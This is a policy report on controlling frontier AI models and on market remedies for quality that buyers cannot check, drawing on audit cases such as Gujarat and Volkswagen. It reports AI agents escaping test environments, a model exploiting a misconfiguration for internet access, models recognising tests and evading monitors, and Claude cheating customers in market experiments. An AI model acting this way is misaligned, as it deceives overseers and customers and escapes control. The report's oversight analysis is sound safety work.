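Anthropic is right, and its point is a serious objection to keeping the most powerful models for internal use. Keeping them internal makes sense if the main worry is what customers would do with them. But if companies can't control the models in their own tests, as the sources claim, it removes much less of the danger.

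### OpenAI's November requirements

OpenAI published its requirements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The table follows the outline in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Monitors track all activity by the most capable models; teams of models try to escape; work pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet |
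| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Outside users and their tools | OpenAI runs further safety tests and reviews alerts from internal use; outsiders test the most capable models |

OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. These are sensible precautions, but in July the slow part was deciding to halt. The agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until 19 July.

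In August, OpenAI said that staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been far better than 11 days, but at July's average rate the agents would still have exchanged nearly 300 messages in that time. Automatic pauses are therefore worth having wherever false alarms are tolerable.

A fully isolated model is of little use for most work, so the isolation ends when internal use begins. From then on, safety depends largely on alignment tests and monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra shows signs of recognising tests and an improved ability to evade monitors, which suggests that both safeguards are becoming less reliable.

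### Whether delaying public release does harm

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that holding models back from public release can make the world less safe. A model that does AI research inside a company helps determine the goals of its successors. A safety check just before public release could come too late, because by then a dangerous successor may be able to fake good behaviour and competition will push the company to release it.

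While a company delays release, everyone else is reacting to older models. Researchers can't study the new one, governments underestimate what is coming, and the company gains power relative to the rest of society. According to the essay, giving selected partners access probably doesn't solve this, because much of the benefit comes from the public seeing for itself what AI can do.

The gap between a company's internal and public models can grow even if the release delay stays the same. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every six months, and a company releases each model six months after it starts using the model internally (both numbers are invented). Its internal models can then handle tasks twice as long as its public models can. If the internal models speed up research so that the doubling takes two months, the same delay means they can handle tasks 2^(6/2)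 = 8 times as long.

The essay therefore recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models that can nearly automate AI research, it favors public release before companies use them for that research.

An obvious objection to public release is that attackers get the model too. According to the essay, delay reduces misuse in the near term, but its later effects are unclear or harmful. The essay also says that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was then withholding, posed little risk of a global catastrophe. But smaller disasters matter too. Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and an immediate public release would have let attackers look for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them.

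Public release also helps rival companies, which can use the model in their AI research or train their own models on its answers. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest downside of its proposal.

A company can narrow the gap without releasing the model by publishing its test results, its incidents and an account of what its internal models do. This is a poor substitute for using the model, but it would give governments and researchers much of the information they need. If OpenAI had published what its team saw in May, other companies could have checked their own systems about six weeks before the attack.

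The argument against delaying release is strongest for models that do AI research. If a company withholds such a model on safety grounds but uses it to help build the next one, the company leaves the more dangerous use unrestricted. A limited delay while defenders fix flaws is much easier to justify for a model whose main danger is misuse by outsiders.

### Stopping use or training

If a model isn't safe enough for staff, the company can stop using it, or stop training it before it is finished. OpenAI did both after the Hugging Face incident. It quarantined the research model's weights and paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for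 deployment, and a longer hold on the largest planned run.

OpenAI stopped work again from 20 September to 1 October, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI noticed the problem and stopped before any comparable attack, which suggests its response had improved.

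Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents.

Stopping use of a model ends the risk from the work it does, but someone could still steal the weights if the company keeps them. AI Futures Notes adds that a model too dangerous to deploy anywhere may be too dangerous to train, because it might escape or persuade people to deploy it. The company may therefore need to consider stopping before the model is finished.

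The main objection to pausing use of a model is that less careful companies will get ahead if only careful ones stop. OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. This is a good argument for common rules, but a weaker one for using a model the company can't control, since its staff can usually keep working with an older one.

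OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The job of explaining why a run is safe would then shift to the people who want to continue it. OpenAI calls fully rigorous safety cases an aspiration, so for now a board would have to judge incomplete ones.

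### What a board should ask

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Directors in that position depend on what management tells them. Before employees start using a model, the board should have written answers to these questions:

1. What can the model reach, and does it need all of it? The answer should cover its own weights, the code that trains its successor and the systems that monitor it.
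2. Would the company sell this model today? If not, management should explain why the reason doesn't apply to employees.
3. Which customer safeguards are off inside the company, including during tests, and who approved that?
4. Will the model help to build or test its successor? If so, someone has to check that work without relying on the same model.
5. What has the model done when it had a chance to exceed its instructions? The board needs the near misses as well as the incidents, and an estimate of how often the model recognises tests.
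6. How long would the company take to notice misbehaviour? Staff can measure this by staging some without warning the people who watch the monitors.
7. Who can stop the model without asking permission, and when did they last practise?
8. Could an outsider reconstruct an incident afterwards? The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should establish, including which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived people and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The company needs to keep those records where the model can't edit them.
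9. Whom will the company tell about an incident, how soon, and which laws already require it to?
10. What finding would make the company stop using the model, and what finding would make it stop training the next one?

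## What economics says about quality that buyers cannot check

Customers will pay extra for a safe model only if they can tell it from an unsafe one. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, mostly in markets such as used cars, insurance and repairs, and have found several solutions. Each works only under conditions that AI safety often doesn't meet.

### How unsafe products drive out safe ones

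Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of second-hand cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). An owner learns how good a car is by driving it. Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left on sale are lemons. When Akerlof shared the 2001 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

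Here is the argument with invented numbers for AI. Buyers value a safe product at 100 and an unsafe one at 20. A safe product costs 70 to make and an unsafe one costs 10. Half the products are safe, and only the sellers know which. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60.

Sellers of safe products would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers realise that only unsafe products remain, and the price falls to 20. Nobody is cheated at that price, but each safe product no longer sold would have been worth 30 more to a buyer than it cost to make. Akerlof counts both this lost trade and the losses of cheated buyers among the costs of dishonesty.

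If the share of safe products is *q*, safe sellers stay only when

100*q* + 20(1 − *q*) ≥ 70, which gives *q* ≥ 0.625.

So a market can keep all its safe products when they make up 63% of the total, but loses them all at 62%. A few careless newcomers could be enough to drive the safe products out.

Akerlof's own example is more extreme. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so buyers won't pay *p*. At prices above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is still worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

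This collapse depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. If owners knew no more than buyers, they would value each car at the average quality of 1, buyers would pay up to 1.5, and trade would go ahead. Similarly, a market for AI models may look healthy even if nobody knows which models are safe.

### Five remedies and what each one needs

With **disclosure**, sellers of good products prove their quality. Suppose five products are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and buyers offer the average, 60. The seller of the best product proves its quality and charges 100. The remaining four average 50, so the seller of the next best product does the same, and so on until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by proving its quality.

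This works if buyers can check the proof, the proof is cheap, and buyers treat silence as bad news. In the AI example, a safe seller can afford to spend up to 30 on proof. But *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that real sellers disclose selectively, delay bad news or bury it in complexity. An AI developer can publish a flattering benchmark and say little about the model's safety risks.

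A **warranty** moves the risk to the seller. It also signals safety, because the promise costs a seller little if the product rarely fails. An unsafe seller who passes as safe makes 100 − 10 = 90 per sale, compared with 10 for selling honestly, so the expected payout has to be at least 80 to remove the temptation. A promise to pay 80 is enough if buyers always discover that a product is unsafe, but if they discover it one time in 20, the seller has to promise 1,600, or 16 times the price. So a warranty works only if buyers notice failures and the seller has enough money to pay for them.

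**Reputation** works through future sales. Akerlof gives the example of restaurant chains on American highways, where travellers don't know the local places but do know the chain, and can avoid it afterwards if the food is bad. Suppose a seller expects to make *N* sales in all, and could pass off unsafe products as safe until buyers find out after *n* sales. Honest selling earns 30*N*. Cheating earns 90*n* while it lasts and 10 a sale afterwards, so it pays if

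90*n* + 10(*N* − *n*) > 30*N*, or *n* > *N*/4.

Reputation therefore keeps this seller honest only if buyers find out within the first quarter of its sales. It also favours established companies, because a careful newcomer has no record to lose. Akerlof warned that private institutions of this kind can concentrate power.

**Certification** uses a third party to check quality. The certifier has to be credible and able to measure quality, but it doesn't have to be very accurate to revive a market. If half of all products are safe, and the certifier passes every safe product and 60% of the unsafe ones, then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5% of certified products are safe. That is just enough to keep safe sellers in business, before counting the cost of the certificate. More than a third of certified products would still be unsafe. Buyers may accept this because the price they pay reflects the risk,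 but a certificate can revive the market without protecting the public.

Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a monopoly certifier may profit most by revealing very little, for instance only that a product meets a minimum standard, while charging sellers heavily for the certificate. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal more. His analysis assumes that certifiers honestly report what they have promised to report, so corruption would be an additional problem.

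**Liability** makes the seller pay for harm. Unlike a warranty, it applies whether or not the seller agreed to it, and it can cover people who never bought the product. In the example, it deters a seller from making an unsafe product only if the expected damages exceed the 60 saved by doing so. Someone also has to be able to prove what caused the harm, and the seller has to have enough money to pay the damages.

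### When the seller also decides what the buyer needs

A car mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence" for qualities such as the value of that repair, and argued that fraud could survive competition because checking the seller's advice is expensive. Similarly, if an AI developer tells a hospital that a basic filter is sufficient, the hospital may never learn whether it needed a better one.

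In 2006, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer set out when markets can work even though buyers cannot check quality. Erlei and Meub (2026) give a numerical version in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. A customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6.

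Sellers can cheat by providing too little treatment, providing too much, or charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one. The equivalents in AI would be skimping on safety work, selling safeguards the customer doesn't need, and billing for tests that nobody ran.

- **With no rule**, a selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the high price. Customers expect this, so they'll pay no more than 3 for a treatment that works half the time. They gain 2 on average and the seller earns 1.
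- **With verifiability**, customers can see which treatment they got, though not whether they needed it. The seller has to charge the matching price and will favour the treatment with the higher profit margin. Prices of 3 and 7 give the same margin on both, which removes the reason to cheat. Customers gain 5 on average.
- **With liability**, the seller has to solve the problem. Competition pushes the price to 5, which the seller charges everyone. Customers again gain 5 on average, although those with small problems pay too much.

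In a market with four customers, total income is 12 under no rule and 24 under either verifiability or liability, so in theory the two are equally good. But the theory assumes that customers have the same odds and the same stakes, and accept treatment from whichever seller they approach. It also assumes that sellers compete, diagnose every problem correctly at no cost, and are honest when cheating wouldn't pay better.

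### What happened when people played the market

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory on 936 participants, who played sellers and customers for money. The experiment varied whether sellers were liable, whether customers could verify the treatment, whether sellers could build a reputation, and whether they competed.

Liability was crucial, while verifiability had at best a minor effect and reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but it didn't make the market more efficient when sellers weren't liable.

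Erlei and Meub reproduce some of the detailed results for competitive markets without liability. When customers could neither verify the treatment nor recognise sellers from earlier rounds, sellers undertreated 73% of the customers with big problems, and the groups achieved only 13% of the possible gains from trade. When customers could verify the treatment, undertreatment fell to 53% and the gains rose to 34%. When they could also recognise sellers, undertreatment fell to 36% and the gains rose to 46%. These improvements make "at best minor" seem a little harsh for these markets, but the theory had predicted that verifiability alone would achieve all the possible gains.

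*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) found a clearer contrast in a version where each market lasted a single round, with about 300 people in each role. About 65% of customers bought when sellers faced no rule, and about the same share bought under verifiability, but roughly 80% bought when sellers were liable.

One likely reason is that customers have more to work out under verifiability. They have to compare the seller's profit on each treatment to see which one the seller would rather provide, whereas under liability they only need to know that the seller must fix the problem. Most of Erlei's human sellers set prices that gave them no reason to cheat, but this didn't attract more customers.

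For AI, the closest thing to verifiability is proof that a developer served the model it named or ran the tests it charged for. Buyers would still have to judge whether those tests were adequate. The experiments suggest that many buyers wouldn't make good use of such proof on their own, so an auditor who confirms the procedures should also say whether they were adequate.

### Language models as sellers

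Erlei also replaced some players with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The table gives results for single-round markets. Efficiency is actual income as a share of the maximum possible. The version of Claude that sold to people had instructions to maximise the seller's earnings and had no data from earlier markets.

| Rule | People selling to people: efficiency | Claude selling to people: efficiency | Claude selling to Claude: customers who bought |
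|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | 0% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% | 100% |

Without liability, Claude set its prices too high as a seller and did not trust other copies of itself as a customer. This distrust was often justified, because Claude cheated by default when selling. Human sellers were much more honest than the theory assumes, and only about 30% planned to cheat any customers. With liability, Claude was as efficient a seller as humans were, but customers got less of the benefit. Groups of human customers gained 10.1 from human sellers and 7.6 from Claude, while the sellers' earnings rose from 5.2 to 12.4.

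In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. When customers could see the objective and no other rule applied, efficiency was 74%, compared with 52% when they couldn't. The share of customers choosing a model told to maximise the seller's payoff fell from 53% to 11%, while the share choosing one told to maximise the joint payoff of seller and customer rose from 20% to 58%.

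That is encouraging for disclosure, but the experimenter guaranteed that the stated objectives were true. Erlei expects that without regulation, customers would mostly dismiss such statements, because a selfish seller has an incentive to claim a generous objective.

Even if a developer truthfully states the objective it gave its model, that objective may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour, so buyers still need evidence of what the model does. When Claude traded with copies of itself under verifiability, sellers told to care only about fairness still undertreated about half the customers with big problems. Under liability, sellers told to maximise the joint payoff overcharged 92% of the time, since overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without reducing the joint payoff.

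Erlei and Meub repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1 and included markets that lasted 16 rounds. Customers soon started buying as prices fell, but cheating hardly declined. With no stated objective and no rule, sellers planned to undertreat nearly every customer with a big problem when customers couldn't recognise individual sellers, and 87% when they could. The AI customers chose mainly by price and kept returning to sellers who had cheated them.

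The effect of reputation depended on a single line in the seller's instructions. For sellers with no stated objective, letting customers recognise them raised a group's total income over the 16 rounds from $234 to $322. For sellers told to maximise their own payoff, it lowered income from about $15 a round to $9.75. Customers in those markets earned $55 as a group over the whole game but could have earned $102 by staying out of the market. Verifiability could also reduce gains. When sellers were anonymous and had no stated objective, it cut the share of possible gains achieved from 47% to 9%.

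A busy market is therefore weak evidence of quality, at least when AI agents do the buying, which matters for companies that let agents choose their software suppliers. But each study tested one model, and small changes in the instructions changed its behaviour a lot, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models.

The experiments also tested liability under ideal conditions. The software prevented a liable seller from leaving a problem unsolved, whereas a real court acts after the harm and may misjudge its cause. Sellers always knew what the customer needed, and nobody outside the market could be harmed. The results show how much an enforceable duty can achieve, but not whether anyone could enforce one for a hidden flaw in an AI model.

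### Users choosing among good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues studied buyers' behavior in an experiment with 330 participants. Each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin image showed cancer. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the participant's group.

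Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label that was only partly reliable, because a third of the lemons also scored well on it. A final group, which faced nine lemons, saw both this label and one for data quality, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

Without labels, people delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from experience. The accuracy label helped them choose better, though it didn't make them delegate more often. It added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions with three lemons and about 0.8 with six, but made no clear difference with nine.

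A high accuracy label is a weaker sign of quality if more of the systems are lemons. When there are six lemons, four good systems and two of the lemons have the label, so a system with the label is good 67% of the time. When there are nine, one good system and three of the lemons have it, and the figure falls to 25%. A mediocre safety label would likewise be most useful in a market that is already fairly safe.

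Even people who could identify the good system delegated only 58% of their decisions to it, perhaps because they were overconfident or wanted to stay in control. Giving buyers the facts therefore doesn't guarantee that they will act on them.

The study doesn't test safety directly. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, but nobody can get that feedback on a flaw that appears once a year. Prices and sellers were also fixed, so good systems couldn't leave the market as Akerlof's good cars do. Erlei, Cau and colleagues note that if the lemons had been unsafe rather than inaccurate, users might have underestimated the risk even with full disclosure. The study therefore supports simple, enforceable labels for measurable qualities, but leaves open whether labels would help with qualities nobody can measure.

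### When the seller doesn't know either

These economic models all assume that sellers know their own quality, but a developer may know no more than its customers about how its AI model behaves when unobserved. This weakens disclosure and certification most, but it also weakens warranties as a signal, since an overconfident developer will offer the same warranty as a careful one.

Developers usually know how hard they tried to make a model safe, and that can bring back the lemons problem that Akerlof's case of equal ignorance avoids. Suppose a careful developer spends 70 and gets a safe model 90% of the time, while a careless one spends 10 and gets a safe model 10% of the time. Neither can tell how its own model turned out. The careful developer's model is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 on average, and the careless one's is worth 28. If half the developers are careful, buyers again offer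 60, and the careful ones leave because they spend 70.

Here an auditor could keep the market from failing by checking how much care went into each model, even without knowing whether any particular model is safe. That is a good case for auditing a developer's training and testing practices, but only if care improves safety. If careful and careless developers both produced safe models half the time, a certificate of care would raise the price without making anyone safer.

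Liability depends less on what the seller knows, because a developer can owe damages for a flaw it never noticed, and so has a reason to look for flaws. But if no available test or precaution would reduce the risk, liability can only make the developer sell less or not at all.

### When the harm falls on someone else

A warranty protects the buyer, and disclosure, certification and reputation work by changing what buyers will pay, so none of them does much for people outside the sale. Suppose the unsafe product in the first example, which costs 10 and is worth 20 to its buyer, also does an average of 50 in harm to strangers. An honest seller and a fully informed buyer would still both gain from the sale, but the net loss, counting the harm to strangers, would be 40. Some buyers might even prefer an unsafe AI model because it refuses fewer requests.

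Making the seller liable for the harm to victims can fix this, because the product then costs 10 + 50 = 60 to supply and nobody will buy it. But victims have to trace the harm to a particular model and developer, which is easier with a hosted service's records than with an altered copy of open weights. The developer may also have earned nothing from the copy that did the damage.

When a company uses a model internally, no customer can reward it for being careful. An incident can still damage its reputation, but only if someone finds out. Market remedies are therefore weakest for internal use, which is also the kind of deployment outsiders can see least. Liability could still apply, and so could rules that don't depend on a sale.

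### When disasters are rare

Reputation and warranties both depend on failures happening soon enough for buyers to learn from them. Suppose a careless developer runs a 1% risk of disaster each year. It has a 0.99^10 ≈ 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and until one happens its record looks the same as a careful competitor's. In the earlier calculation, reputation worked only if buyers caught a cheat within the first quarter of its sales. Reputation would therefore do little to deter this developer, whose first disaster would take a century to occur on average.

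Reputation is also partly shared. Akerlof noted that when buyers judge products by the average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group of sellers. Blame is probably shared in the same way. If one company's model causes a disaster, customers and governments may turn against every AI developer. Careful developers would then lose business too, and the careless company would bear only part of the loss.

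Liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent rare disasters when the damage can exceed what the company owns. If a disaster costing $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and precautions that removed the risk would be worth up to that much to society. But a company with $10 billion to lose faces an expected loss of only $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm, and has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. Requiring the company to carry insurance could narrow the gap if an insurer were willing to cover the full amount and could tell careful developers from careless ones.

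## How other industries have handled unverifiable quality

Factories, banks, carmakers, restaurants and drug companies have all sold things whose quality buyers couldn't check. Regulators have tried several remedies, and researchers have measured some of the results, in one case with a randomised experiment.

### Who pays the auditor: pollution in Gujarat

People living near a factory can't tell how polluted its waste water is, and the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has about 20,000 plants to oversee. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

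The scheme had sensible safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

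Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
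3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of those plants, without warning the auditors. The table shows how often readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

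| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%.

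Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system. So the improvement came from changing the firms' incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

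The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because the regulator was willing to act on the results, and might have changed little otherwise.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when those readings are capped. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

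AI audits have much the same conflict of interest. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can choose a different one next time. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the evaluators. An unusually low price would be a warning sign for AI audits as well. If even a basic audit costs several hundred thousand dollars, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, nobody can do one properly for $20,000.

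Repeating only some audits also costs much less than repeating all of them. If an auditor falsifies its reports on ten plants and each plant has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

Repeat checks only work if a second team can measure the same thing. A second inspector can take another sample of waste water and test it with the same instruments. A second AI evaluator can rerun a test of whether a model can break into a network, but has no reliable way to measure how the model behaves when unobserved. Two evaluators might agree because the model recognised that it was being tested both times.

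Random assignment would also be harder for AI. The Gujarat experiment could draw on dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and some have expertise in only one kind of risk. An evaluator may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. For AI, this probably means assigning evaluators for two or three years and preventing the developer from dismissing them during that time.

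### What happens when the seller picks the rater: mortgage securities

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Investors could rarely examine all the loans, so they relied on ratings from agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The bank selling the security chose the agency and paid for the rating.

Many credit ratings turned out to be badly wrong. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A, its highest grade, in 2006.

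A bank can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a bad security the top rating, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that shows the security to all three and publishes only the best rating has a 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% chance of getting the top rating. Investors see a rating from an agency that is right about bad securities 80% of the time, but they don't see the ratings the bank rejected.

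The agencies also had a financial reason to be generous. Two 2011 studies that Duflo and colleagues cite found evidence of this. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency that judged securities backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored the securities after their sale was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

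These studies don't prove that payment caused the whole failure. The agencies also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once. If five regional housing markets each have a 10% chance of a slump, the chance that all five slump together is 1 in 100,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 10 if they always move together. Even an agency with no conflict of interest could have given a security a triple-A rating if it assumed the markets were independent.

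Regulation made the problem worse by giving buyers a reason to want a high rating even if it was inaccurate. Rules on how much capital banks had to hold, for example, treated highly rated securities as safer. Similarly, if an AI law accepts a certificate from any approved evaluator, developers may look for the most lenient one, and customers who only want to comply with the law may not object.

After the crisis, reforms mostly left the basic arrangement in place. Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, the agencies began charging for ratings upfront, which made their income less dependent on giving the rating the bank wanted. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services they could offer to companies they rate, and told US regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. Congress also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study having an independent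 body assign agencies to securities, but the commission didn't adopt the system. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

An AI developer could shop for evaluations in much the same way. It could commission three private evaluations and publish one, or publish only the favorable chapters. Publicly registering each evaluation and its questions before it starts would let outsiders see which results are missing. Assigning evaluators independently would do more to prevent this, but registration doesn't require a new body to choose evaluators or a pool of money to pay them.

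Researchers could eventually work out which ratings of mortgage securities had been wrong by seeing whether borrowers paid. But if an AI model with a hidden flaw never encounters the situation that triggers it, nobody may ever learn that its evaluator made a mistake.

### Products that behave differently under test: Volkswagen's diesels

Most drivers can't measure the nitrogen oxides in their car's exhaust. Regulators measured them in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance.

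Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where emissions rose far above the limit.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a research organisation called the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which made it harder to blame the instruments or the roads.

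The explanation came more than a year after this discovery. Volkswagen first told regulators that the readings had technical causes, and issued a recall that it said would fix the problem. California's regulator tested the recalled cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after US regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

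Regulators then made tests harder to recognise. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would add tests under conditions drivers might meet in normal use, without telling manufacturers what these would be. The European Union had been developing a road test before the scandal, and in 2017 it began requiring new models to pass one. At first, a car could pass while emitting 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators had accepted that a realistic test could be more useful than an artificial one, even with a looser limit.

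Volkswagen's software is the closest parallel to evaluation awareness in AI, but Volkswagen's engineers wrote it deliberately, so investigators could discover it through documents, staff or the code itself. A model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it to, and nobody can yet search its weights for the equivalent of Volkswagen's code. An auditor might therefore interview every employee of an AI developer, find no dishonesty and still miss the problem.

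The road test also had a big advantage over any current test of AI behaviour, since an instrument measured the pollution in the exhaust directly, whether or not the software had recognised a test. A person checking code written by a model can miss a subtle flaw. Testing AI in realistic conditions therefore solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to recognise bad behaviour when it occurs.

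Still, evaluators can copy part of the method. With customers' permission, a host can let an auditor randomly sample real work the model has completed and compare it with the model's behaviour in tests. A large difference would be a warning even if nobody could explain it. The West Virginia researchers didn't need to know how Volkswagen's software worked to show that the laboratory results were misleading.

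It would also help to have someone retest after a developer says it has fixed a problem. Volkswagen's recall might have ended the investigation if California hadn't checked the cars again.

### Whether published grades work: restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles

Diners usually can't see a restaurant's kitchen. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years but didn't require them to show customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later, the county voted to introduce grade cards for restaurant windows, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

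*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20%. Restaurants with an A grade also earned about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue hadn't responded to hygiene scores before the cards.

The first two findings don't show that kitchens got cleaner, because inspectors might have become more lenient once a low grade could drive away a restaurant's customers. Jin and Leslie therefore used the fall in illness in the hospital figures to argue that the improvement was real.

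Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the earlier study's illness result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues at first accepted Jin and Leslie's result. They began to doubt it while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grading around Seattle, when they found that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues then collected records from 1983 to 2009, along with reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

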